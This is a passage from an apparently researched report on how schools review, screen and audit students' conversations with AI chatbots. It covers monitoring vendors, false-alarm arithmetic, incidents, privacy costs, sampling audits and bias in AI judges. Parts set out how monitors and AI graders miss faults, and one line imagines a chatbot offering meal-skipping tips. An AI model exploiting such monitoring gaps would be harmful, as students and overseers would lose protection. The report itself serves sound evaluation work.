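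Knowing the student could also make the work more upsetting. Reading that a child she teaches wants to die may affect a reviewer more than a stranger's post would, and she may feel responsible for what happens next. Most student conversations are harmless, so she should see far less disturbing material than a platform moderator. But even if such messages came only a few times a year, schools would need a second trained adult to take over the case and would need to give the reviewer time away from the queue afterwards.

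## What happens when software picks the student conversations people read

Many American schools already pay for flagged review, usually as part of software that scans whatever students type on school accounts. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) found 14 companies that sell such monitoring and studied their websites. Ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, and 12 said they monitored students around the clock. Only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags, so with the other eight, the first person to look at an alert may be a school employee.

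### The path of a flag

Gaggle, one of the largest of these companies, monitors about six million students. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that when Gaggle's software finds a possible sign of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at the company. If Gaggle's staff think the matter could be serious, they alert the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. A counsellor or principal then decides whether to speak to the student, call her parents or do nothing. One counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, received three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases.

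A word list would probably miss the thirteen-year-old's remark about not being here next week, but a language model that read the whole conversation might flag it for the company's reviewer.

The company's check can be very quick. Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former Gaggle moderators for *Meet the gatekeepers of students’ private lives*. Contractors paid $10 an hour did the first check and were under pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The tutors in the Eedi simulation worked at about that pace, but they were reviewing short mathematics messages. The contractors said their training consisted of a slideshow and an online quiz, and none had worked in school safety or mental health. They passed doubtful items to a smaller group of employees, who contacted the schools.

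Gaggle's spokeswoman said the first check needed little training because contractors forwarded anything that raised "any possible doubt". That rule is sensible when missing something could lead to a death, but the quota rewarded speed. One contractor told Keierleber he was relieved to see harmless chatter, because dismissing it quickly left him more time for difficult items. These accounts are more than four years old, and Gaggle may have changed its practice since.

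### Why most flags are false

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a fault, and that a screener catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound conversations. All three figures are assumed. The predictive value, v, is the share of flags that are true. For prevalence p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

v = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

which here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or 4.3%. The reviewer reads about 22 sound conversations for every faulty one. The table shows how the result changes with a better screener or a second check, for 10,000 conversations of which 10 are faulty.

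| Arrangement | True flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener as described | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Screener that catches every fault | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Screener with false alarms cut to 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Original screener, then a company reviewer | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |

The last row assumes that the reviewer passes on 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Her check makes the alerts that reach the school far more likely to be correct, but it lowers the overall hit rate from 90% to 81%. Catching the last few faults hardly changes the predictive value, so a vendor that wants schools to trust its alerts should work on reducing false alarms.

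Even with so many false flags, reading the flagged conversations is feasible. If each student in the 50,000-student district had one conversation a day, the original screener would flag about 1,044 conversations daily, 45 of them correctly. At an assumed five minutes per flag, the district would need about 15 reviewers, compared with the 202 it would need to approve every draft.

Only about 4% of what those reviewers read would be faulty, compared with 14% in the earlier table, so they would still be looking for something rare. One former Gaggle moderator told Keierleber that the software flagged harmless material "99% of the time", including pictures of sunsets and essays on the Second World War. If he remembers correctly, only 1% of the flagged material was a real concern, the same prevalence at which people in Wolfe's baggage experiment missed 30% of targets.

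### What the companies' counts include

Over 138 days, Securly flagged 47,429 student prompts for possible self-harm, violence or bullying, or about 344 a day across all the districts that used the feature. One person working at Gaggle's quota could look at a day's flagged prompts in 70 minutes.

The company's claim that about 2% of prompts were worrying is harder to interpret, because elsewhere on the same page the 2% is a share of "flagged conversations". The figure probably comes from dividing the 47,429 prompts by all 2.25 million conversations, which gives 2.1%. But a conversation usually contains several prompts, so the share of prompts should be lower. The total may also include conversations in districts that didn't use the flagging feature, which would make the true rate higher. Securly doesn't publish the numbers needed to correct for either problem.

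ChatGPT accounted for 37% of the conversations and 76% of the flags. It had about 43 flagged prompts per 1,000 conversations, compared with 12 for Gemini and 2 for Securly's own chatbot. This difference doesn't establish that ChatGPT is 20 times as dangerous as Securly's chatbot, because students may take their troubles to ChatGPT more often, or the districts that use the flagging feature may use more ChatGPT.

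Securly also hasn't published how many of its flags were correct. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reports that in an earlier batch of data, Securly flagged about 2% of AI interactions but only 0.4% of internet searches. Securly's chief executive said it was too early to explain the difference, but noted that the company had spent years refining its search screener and had only just started on AI. Some of the extra flags could therefore be false alarms, though students may also tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search box. At least some flags mattered. One student had asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly identified the student to the district.

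Gaggle's totals are much larger because they cover emails, documents and photographs as well as chats. *Spyware turned this Kansas high school into a 'red zone'* (McCoy, 2024), a critical opinion column, cites the company's claim that it analysed 28 billion items from 2018 to 2023 and flagged 162 million for review, or about 0.6%. Gaggle estimates that it saved 5,790 lives in that period, which would be about one for every 28,000 flags.

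That estimate isn't a measured count of prevented deaths. When Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in a single year, Education Week (2021) reported that the number came from districts' reports, flagged material containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. Gaggle told McCoy that the head of its safety team checks each case against set criteria and that a second audit follows. Those checks may make the counting consistent. A student with a suicide plan needs help urgently, but the checks can't show that every such student would have died without the alert.

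### How schools judged the alerts

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of ten months of public records from Lawrence, Kansas, which gives a rare outside look at how often alerts are right. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts, about four a day, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms triggered by homework. In one case, Gaggle flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

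A predictive value of just over one-third is far better than 4%, but human reviewers check the software's flags before Gaggle alerts a school, so the flags alone were probably less accurate. The figure is close to the last row of the table above, though many other combinations of rates would produce the same result. It also depends on the judgement of officials, who could have dismissed a real alert. Since most of what Gaggle scans isn't chat, a screener for chatbot conversations might do better or worse.

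False alarms affect some students more than others. Bryan and Lurye found that about 10% of students in Vancouver triggered an alert within a year, compared with about one in four at the district's arts school. One girl there had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. In Lawrence, administrators questioned students in a photography class about supposed nudity, but the students' backup copies showed none. Students whose coursework involves fiction, art or difficult subjects will set off a screener more often, even if they are in no more danger than other students.

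### Screening the student or the chatbot

These products mostly look for danger in what students write. Lightspeed Systems' *AI Is Here. But Is AI Safe for Students?* describes software that alerts staff when a student types a worrying prompt, "regardless of AI response". The company's own reviewers look at the alert only if the school has enabled that option. Alerting staff regardless of the reply makes sense for student safety, because a student who writes about suicide needs an adult even if the chatbot's reply was perfect.

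But a screener of this kind will miss most of the faults that reviewers of a chatbot are supposed to catch. If the thirteen-year-old asks whether x = 22/3 is right and the chatbot says yes, neither message contains any sign of danger. The same is true when the chatbot gives her a full solution too early. A harmful reply reaches a reviewer only if the student's own message was alarming, so it could go unnoticed if the chatbot answered an innocent question about lunch with tips for skipping meals. A school that buys this software may wrongly believe that the people checking on its students are also checking the chatbot.

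Some software does respond to requests for schoolwork. Securly counted 486,744 conversations, about 22% of the total, in which the system blocked or redirected at least one prompt under district policy. In nearly 93% of these, students were trying to get the chatbot to complete an assignment. Blocking or redirecting a prompt can prevent some bad teaching, but it doesn't test whether the explanation the student eventually gets is correct.

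A school could screen the replies instead, but the base-rate problem would remain. Eedi's tutors found a factual error in about one draft in 700. A screener that caught 90% of these errors and wrongly flagged 2% of sound drafts would flag about 16 sound drafts for each wrong one, and a reviewer would have to check the mathematics in all of them. On open questions, the false-alarm rate would probably be well above 2%, since the AI grader tested in Lausanne matched instructors' ratings only about 55% of the time. Screening works better where a program can recalculate the answer.

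### Missed cases

The companies' records do little to help a school count the faults their software missed. When McCoy asked whether Gaggle also counted lives lost, the company took this to mean deaths that followed an alert. It said it had heard of none but couldn't confirm that because of student privacy. Its answer leaves out students who died without setting off an alert, the cases a school would most want to know about.

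Outsiders have tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, used a linked teen account to send repeated, explicit messages that should have triggered an alert, and none arrived. Nelson was writing for BrightCanary, which sells monitoring to parents and benefits from such a result. A handful of messages is also too few to show how often the alerts work. Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, also used a simulated teen account and found delayed enforcement among other gaps. Schools could run similar tests on their own screeners with invented student accounts, as long as the staff who receive the alerts know in advance, or can quickly learn, that no child is in danger.

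Students also learn to avoid the software. The Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but students found workarounds once they knew it was flagging them. Keierleber cites a survey by the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology in which more than half of students said school monitoring kept them from sharing their true thoughts online. If troubled students move to their own phones, the school will see fewer flags and may think its students are doing better.

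People can also dismiss a correct flag. A former Gaggle employee told Keierleber that she had raised an item that suggested child sexual abuse and included clear plans to meet, and that the company told her it was less serious than she thought.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company banned the account but didn't refer her to the police, who allege that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. Some urged the company to alert the authorities, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI's policy was to contact police only when the risk was imminent, because broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

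The software had found the account, and some of the people who reviewed it had recognised the danger. The failure was in deciding whom to tell. A lower threshold for contacting police might have saved lives, but it would also have sent police to many users who were never going to hurt anyone, and one case isn't enough to determine where the threshold should be. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government in a letter that it had changed its rules for referring violent cases to the police and would strengthen them further.

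### How quickly someone responds

Alerts can reach schools fast. A student in West Palm Beach told Lurye a secondhand story about two classmates who typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. She said Lightspeed's software caught it, and staff or police took the classmates away "like five minutes later". This happened at school, where adults were on hand.

Alerts are harder to handle at night and on weekends. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and Bloss studied, 12 monitor students at all hours, but only two say their own staff provide crisis response. The rest need someone from the school to answer the phone, even in the middle of the night. If nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student, which Bryan and Lurye describe as rare. But in an essay for Time, researchers from the think tank RAND write that many schools automatically send suicide alerts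 to the police on weekends and holidays, because no staff are available to review them. An officer then makes the decision that a counsellor would otherwise make.

OpenAI has its own reviewers for ChatGPT. According to its *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software detects prompts that suggest serious self-harm, and a small trained team checks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI alerts a parent who has linked accounts with the teenager, but not the school. When the feature launched in 2025, Bitdefender reported that parents could expect an alert within a few hours. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes similar alerts for adults, which the company aims to review in under an hour.

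A school chatbot can also respond before a person does. Alongside, a wellness program for students, asks the student whether it has understood the danger correctly. If she says yes, it directs her to a crisis line, helps her write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If she says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. This spares staff many urgent false alarms, but a student who is in danger and denies it could wait up to a day for help.

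Most of these times are company targets or anecdotes. In Europe, Meta has to publish its median time for acting on notices, and a school could ask its vendor for the same figure, broken down by school hours, nights and weekends. The school should also time its own staff, since an alert that arrives in one minute is of little use if the counsellor doesn't open it until Monday.

### Whether a few true alerts justify many false ones

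The companies accept that they raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) argues that it is better to alert a parent when there may be no real danger "than to stay silent". Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Keierleber that its software errs on the side of caution because district leaders are so worried about students. School staff often agree. A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know, and the superintendent of Highline, near Seattle, credits Gaggle with saving lives there, in one case by catching a suicide note early one morning.

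This argument depends on how much a false alarm costs. Suppose that acting on a true alert does an amount of good B, and acting on a false one does harm H. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

v × B > (1 − v) × H

At a predictive value of 4.3%, the benefit of a true alert has to be more than 22 times the harm of a false alarm for flagging to do more good than harm. At the rate in Lawrence, where officials took just over a third of alerts seriously, the benefit need only be about twice the harm. Even 4.3% is easy to justify if a false alarm leads to a kind five-minute conversation with a counsellor, because a true alert might save a life, but flagging may do more harm than good if a false alarm leads to an arrest.

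Some alerts do lead to arrests. In 2023, a 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in an online chat with classmates, after they teased her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Patterson told Lurye that the school hadn't used Gaggle as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so an arrest was a foreseeable result of flagging jokes there.

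In a similar case that began with a chatbot, Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025) reports that a 13-year-old typed the question on a school laptop in DeLand, and that Gaggle alerted the campus police officer. The boy said he was joking. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1215* reports that a 15-year-old in Volusia County, Florida, was detained after Gaggle flagged a written shooting threat that the student reportedly said wasn't serious. Police can't safely ignore such messages, but a district can have a counsellor or principal who knows the student see ambiguous alerts first, as long as one is on duty.

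Mental health alerts can also lead to involuntary hospitalisation. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 such hospitalisations over four years, about one for every seven alerts. They may have saved some students' lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember such involuntary examinations as traumatic.

There is little evidence that the software helps students. RAND's interviews with school staff and health workers found real cases in which it identified a student at risk, according to K-12 Dive. But Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, roughly the price of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school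 with too few counsellors to respond. A district deciding whether to buy a screener should therefore consider what the same money would do if spent on staff.

### The cost to privacy

Reviewing flagged conversations exposes students' private writing even when everyone behaves well. At a predictive value of 4.3%, strangers read 22 harmless conversations for each one that matters. One moderator told Keierleber that she worked from the bleachers at her child's basketball games, hiding a screen that sometimes showed nude pictures of students. O'Daffer and Bloss note that students who have only a school device are watched more than those who can afford their own.

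The records can also leak. After a public records request, Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, including role-play with chatbots. Gaggle had not password-protected the screenshots because it wanted emergency contacts to open them quickly at night. It now requires a login after 72 hours. Bryan and Lurye found that at least six of the students had potentially been outed to school officials as gay or transgender. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Patterson replies that school computers are the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, and that schools will be held liable if they miss a threat.

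When OpenAI alerts parents about a teenager, it tells them the general reason but doesn't send them the conversation. This protects the teenager's privacy but gives parents little information for deciding how worried to be. A school counsellor without the transcript would also struggle to tell a joke from a threat.

Students in Lawrence took the objection to court. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025) reports that nine current and former students accused the district of "drag-net searches and seizures" without any suspicion of wrongdoing. They also say that Gaggle intercepted messages in which students asked for help. Their former journalism adviser had told the school board about one such case, in which a student's email to a trusted teacher went to an administrator instead. If that happens often, the screener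 can delay the help it is meant to bring.

The district argues that the software only flagged material and restricted no speech, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. It also replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, and asked the judge to dismiss the case on that ground. She refused in spring 2026, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated but let the free speech and unlawful search claims against the district continue. She later ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal fees and costs for breaking the state's open records law, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).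 Neither decision settled whether a school may scan everything its students write.

The software that replaced Gaggle in the Lawrence school district covers only the district's Google suite, including Docs, Gmail and Drive, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. It would therefore not send an alert if a student confided in ChatGPT on a school laptop, or if ChatGPT gave her a wrong answer.

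## What checking a sample can and cannot show

A screener's misses leave no record, so a school can estimate them only by having people read some unflagged conversations. In a sampled audit, people read a random fraction of finished conversations and use the results to judge the rest. Most of the arithmetic below follows from elementary probability and needs no source.

### How much reading it takes to see one fault

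Suppose a share p of messages contain a fault. The chance that n randomly chosen messages are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one fault, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is close to 3/p when faults are rare. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The reviewer also has to notice the fault. If she notices a fraction h of the faults she reads, she needs to read about 1/h times as many messages. The last column assumes h is 44%, the share of planted errors that experienced teachers objected to when they checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Nobody has measured this rate for student conversations.

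| Share of messages with a fault | Messages to read if she catches every fault | Messages to read if she catches 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 96 |
| 1% | 299 | 680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 6,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 68,000 |

The first rate is the error rate *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* found in feedback on a statistics mock exam, and the others are assumed. A school could find a fault that common in an afternoon. At 11 seconds per message, the pace the Eedi simulation implies, reviewing 68,000 messages would take about 208 hours and cost about £7,300 in tutor pay.

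Finding one fault proves that a problem exists but gives little information about how common it is. To estimate a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 to within plus or minus half its value, an auditor would need to find about 15 faults, which means reading more than 150,000 messages even if she caught every fault.

The formula also assumes that each message is a separate random draw. An auditor who reads ten replies in each of 3,000 conversations has read 30,000 messages, but faults may cluster within conversations. If a chatbot that misunderstands a student keeps misunderstanding her, those ten replies may provide little more information than one.

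No audit of this kind protects a particular student. Suppose the 50,000-student district has one conversation per student per day, 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a serious fault, and auditors read 500 a day. Five students a day would encounter a serious fault, but the auditors would read a conversation containing one only about every 20 school days. If they caught 44% of the faults they read, they would catch one about every 45 school days, and by then about 225 students would have been affected.

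### What the absence of harmful drafts rules out

By the rule of three, if a sample of n messages contains no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain no faults less than 5% of the time.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful content in 3,617 drafts. Assuming someone properly audited every draft, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200. At eight drafts per conversation, the example district would produce 400,000 drafts a day, so the trial can't rule out about 330 harmful drafts daily, though the true number may well be zero.

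The description of the later audit suggests that it covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. If so, the limit also depends on what share of the harmful drafts the tutors noticed. If they noticed 44%, the limit rises to about 1 in 530.

Counting messages also makes the result for missed signs of distress look better than it is, because these depend largely on how many students are in distress. In the trial, 74 students received tutoring. Even if the audit were perfect, finding no case among them would be compatible with a rate of up to 1 student in 25 over the seven weeks.

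### Passing or failing a chatbot

A school may care less about the exact fault rate than about whether to keep the product. Factories have long made similar decisions about batches of goods through acceptance sampling. The buyer inspects n items and accepts the batch if at most c are faulty. The chance of acceptance, when a share p of all items are faulty, is

P(accept) = sum over k from 0 to c of [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

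Plotting this chance against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table shows four points on the curves of two plans for auditing conversations, assuming reviewers catch every fault.

| True share of faulty conversations | Read 150, allow no faults | Read 525, allow up to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% accepted | over 99.9% accepted |
| 0.5% | 47% | 95% |
| 1% | 22% | 57% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% |

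Both plans reject a chatbot 95% of the time if 2% of its conversations are faulty. But the smaller plan also rejects a chatbot with a 0.5% fault rate more than half the time. Allowing no faults in a small sample makes the decision depend heavily on luck. The larger plan distinguishes the two chatbots well, but it takes about 13 hours of reading at the pace in the staffing estimates.

Checking a sample is much less reliable when the reviewer is inattentive. If she catches only 44% of faults, a chatbot with a true fault rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 0.88%, and the larger plan accepts it 68% of the time instead of 5%. A school should therefore plant errors in the sample to measure the share its reviewers catch before it sets the acceptance limit.

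The school can often stop sooner by checking the evidence after each conversation. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a sequential test in the 1940s. To distinguish a fault rate of 0.5% from one of 2%, the auditor keeps a running score. Each fault adds ln(0.02 / 0.005), or 1.39, and each sound conversation subtracts ln(0.995 / 0.98), or 0.015. She accepts the chatbot if the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it if the score rises to +2.94. These thresholds, ±ln(0.95 / 0.05), keep the risk of either mistake near 5%.

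She would accept after 194 conversations in a row without a fault, and reject after three faults in the first 80 or so. Each fault postpones acceptance by about 92 conversations. On average she would read about 320 conversations if the true fault rate were 0.5% and 210 if it were 2%, compared with 525 under the fixed plan. She has to set the thresholds in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good would accept too many bad chatbots.

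### What a screener leaves behind

Suppose a screener flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, and people read 2,000 of the remaining 98,000 and find no faults. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of the unflagged conversations, or about 147, are faulty. If the readers catch only 44% of faulty conversations, that limit rises to about 333.

Whether 147 missed faults is a lot depends on how many the screener found. If 90 of its flags were correct (an assumed figure), it could have caught anywhere from 38% to 100% of the faults. To establish that it caught at least 90%, people would have to read about a quarter of the unflagged conversations and find no faults. A clean sample of 2,000 is good evidence that fewer than one in a hundred unflagged conversations has a fault, but weak evidence that the screener catches most of the rare faults it is meant to find.

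Lawyers face almost the same problem when they search millions of documents for those they must hand to the other side. Software or keywords select the documents likely to matter, and lawyers call the rest the null set. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article by the law firm Hunton, describes a court-approved "elusion test", in which people read a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. According to Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search*, the order required a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points, which takes a sample of about 2,400 documents however large the collection.

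That margin is for the worst case, in which about half of the documents are relevant. It would be far too loose for a school, since two percentage points of 98,000 is 1,960 conversations. If people read 2,400 conversations and found no faults, the rule of three would give a much tighter upper limit on the fault rate, about 1 in 800.

A more serious weakness is that the elusion test misses relevant documents that reviewers wrongly marked irrelevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, by an executive who has advised plaintiffs, cites a June 2026 study in which the review software calculated that 100% of the relevant documents had been found, because a sample of the null set contained none. When an expert read a random sample from the whole collection without knowing how anyone had classified it, the share found was 64%.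 Reviewers had marked some relevant documents irrelevant after reading them, so those documents never entered the null set. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the review covered 45,004 documents with a team of 24.

Reviewers can also dismiss a flag that was correct. Suppose a school's reviewers upheld 90 of 2,000 flags and dismissed the other 1,910. A second person rereads 500 of the dismissed ones and finds 10 faults, which implies about 38 among all 1,910. The scheme then caught 90 of at least 128 faults, or at most 70%, even if a sample of unflagged conversations contained none.

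Courts have begun to require the wider check. ACEDS describes a 2025 order in litigation over insulin prices, in which the judge rejected a proposal to rely on an elusion sample and instead imposed a method from an earlier case about chicken prices. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* sets out that method, in which 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant are mixed with 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. A school could do almost the same by mixing conversations with upheld flags, dismissed flags and no flags, and giving them to someone who took no part in the original review.

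### Reading more where trouble is likely

When faults are rare, an auditor who reads a random sample of conversations wastes most of her effort on sound ones. In stratified sampling, she divides the conversations into groups, such as ranges of the screener's score, and reads a larger fraction of the suspicious ones. She then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations have borderline scores and 60 of them are faulty, while the other 90,000 have low scores and 9 of them are faulty. A simple random sample of 2,000 would include one or two faulty conversations on average. If the auditor instead reads 1,500 borderline conversations and 500 low-scoring ones, she should find about 11.

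The auditor read one in 5.3 of the borderline group, so each fault she found there counts as 5.3 in the estimate. She read only one in 180 of the low group, so a single fault there would add 180 to the total. If she found none, the low group could still contain up to about 540. Reading more of the borderline group improves the estimate of faults there, but it leaves her with a weaker check on the output that the screener rated safe.

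The social media company Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even items rated safe some chance of selection. In three policy areas, the method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

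Relying too much on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

When faults are very rare, a sample's confidence interval can be misleading. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several sampling methods on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, simple random sampling would find between five and six frauds on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate 92% of the time. The intervals from three methods that used a model to help choose which transactions to label contained it only 63% to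 82% of the time.

Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was frauds that the model had classified as innocent with high confidence. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. A sample that misses all 39 produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Fluent mistakes that a screener rates as safe could mislead a school in the same way, so its auditors should choose a good part of the sample purely at random.

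### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

A language model can grade every conversation for the price of the computing, but it makes mistakes of its own. Statisticians can use a small human-labelled sample to measure those mistakes and subtract them, a method called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for an AI judge, which in words is

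corrected rate = judge's rate on all conversations − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge marks 10.8% of 100,000 conversations as bad teaching. Suppose also that people label a random 1,000 conversations of the same kind without seeing the judge's verdicts, and that they mark 85 as bad while the judge marks 110. The judge overstates the rate in that sample by 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 conversations is 8.3%.

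The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they marked 80 conversations in common, they disagreed on 35 of the 1,000, and the corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.2 points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 8.5%, with a margin of 1.7 points. To match the corrected estimate's precision without the judge, people would have to label about 2,200 conversations.

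*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the judge's predictions are independent of the labelled data, a poor judge doesn't bias the result but only fails to make it more precise. If staff use the 1,000 labelled conversations to improve the judge's instructions, the predictions are no longer independent of that data, so staff need to label a fresh sample for the correction.

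For rare faults, though, the simple formula helps very little. It gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if the share of conversations on which the judge and people disagree is smaller, roughly, than the share that are faulty. Many judges could manage that for bad teaching that occurs in 8% of conversations, but for a fault in 1 of 10,000, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99.99% of the time. More refined versions of the formula rely less on the judge when it is unhelpful, which keeps it from making the estimate worse but leaves the school with roughly the precision of its human labels.

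An older correction shows the same difficulty. If the judge has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, and marks a share m of conversations as faulty, the true prevalence is

p = (m − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the judge marks 0.3% of conversations and catches 90% of faults. The true prevalence is about 0.22% if its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but under 0.06% if that rate is 0.25%. People would have to check several thousand fault-free conversations to distinguish these cases. Because false alarms push the measured rate up when violations are rare, Dobi and colleagues treat any sudden rise as suspect until experts have rechecked the items responsible.

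### When the correction itself is wrong

Both formulas assume the human labels are correct. If people miss 56% of faults and the judge finds more of them, the correction lowers the judge's result to the human rate. Matters of taste may have no single correct label, given that the five Lausanne instructors agreed only 62% of the time on whether an answer was relevant. Labellers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, since tutors who saw an AI's verdict made more errors when it was wrong.

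Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a correction made with prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-labelled conversations differ in kind from those the school wants to measure. This would happen if a school labelled algebra conversations but audited history ones. They prefer the older formula because it remains unbiased in such cases, as long as the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

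Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how easily that condition fails. Fiedler measured an AI judge by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, on another's. The gap was smaller on mathematics. In one comparison, using the same human calibration for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better. So when a vendor replaces the model behind its chatbot, a school can't keep using last term's human labels to correct the judge.

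The judge's instructions can shift its verdicts too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples given to a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most examples showed acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated measured accuracy by up to 26.8 points. Examples skewed equally toward rejections had no such effect. A vendor could introduce this bias unintentionally by illustrating its judge's instructions mainly with good tutoring.

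### Audits of chatbot logs so far

Pinterest has the most complete working system of this kind, although it audits images and posts rather than chatbot output. AI models label more than 100,000 sampled items a day, and people check a random subset of them. Before using a new measure, the company compares the AI's labels with the majority view of three human reviewers. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when the AI's errors grow large enough to matter.

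*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared an AI judge with a blind human rater and also checked a sample of the conversations its detectors had not flagged. Four of these, or 13.8%, contained mistreatment, which implies a sample of 29. The interval around that rate runs from 5.5% to 30.6% and is approximate because the sample was clustered. Even so, a sample this small was enough to show that the detectors had missed a lot of mistreatment.

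In education, the human check is often missing or the sample isn't random. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor with an AI auditor that reads the logs every night, but the comparison with human raters is planned, not done. In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues had an AI model classify over 15,000 teachers' chat threads, chosen to be "semantically representative". A sample that covers the range of topics is sensible for learning what teachers ask about, but it would not support an estimate of the error rate across all threads unless each thread had a known chance of selection.

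*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer to what a school would need. It used provisional AI labels to choose mathematics tutoring dialogues, then had people decide the final labels for students' errors. People attributed errors to gaps in conceptual understanding in more of the dialogues than the AI had. A school that relied only on the AI labels would have misjudged what its students needed, and requiring several AI models to agree would not necessarily have corrected the mistake.

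### Before and after an update

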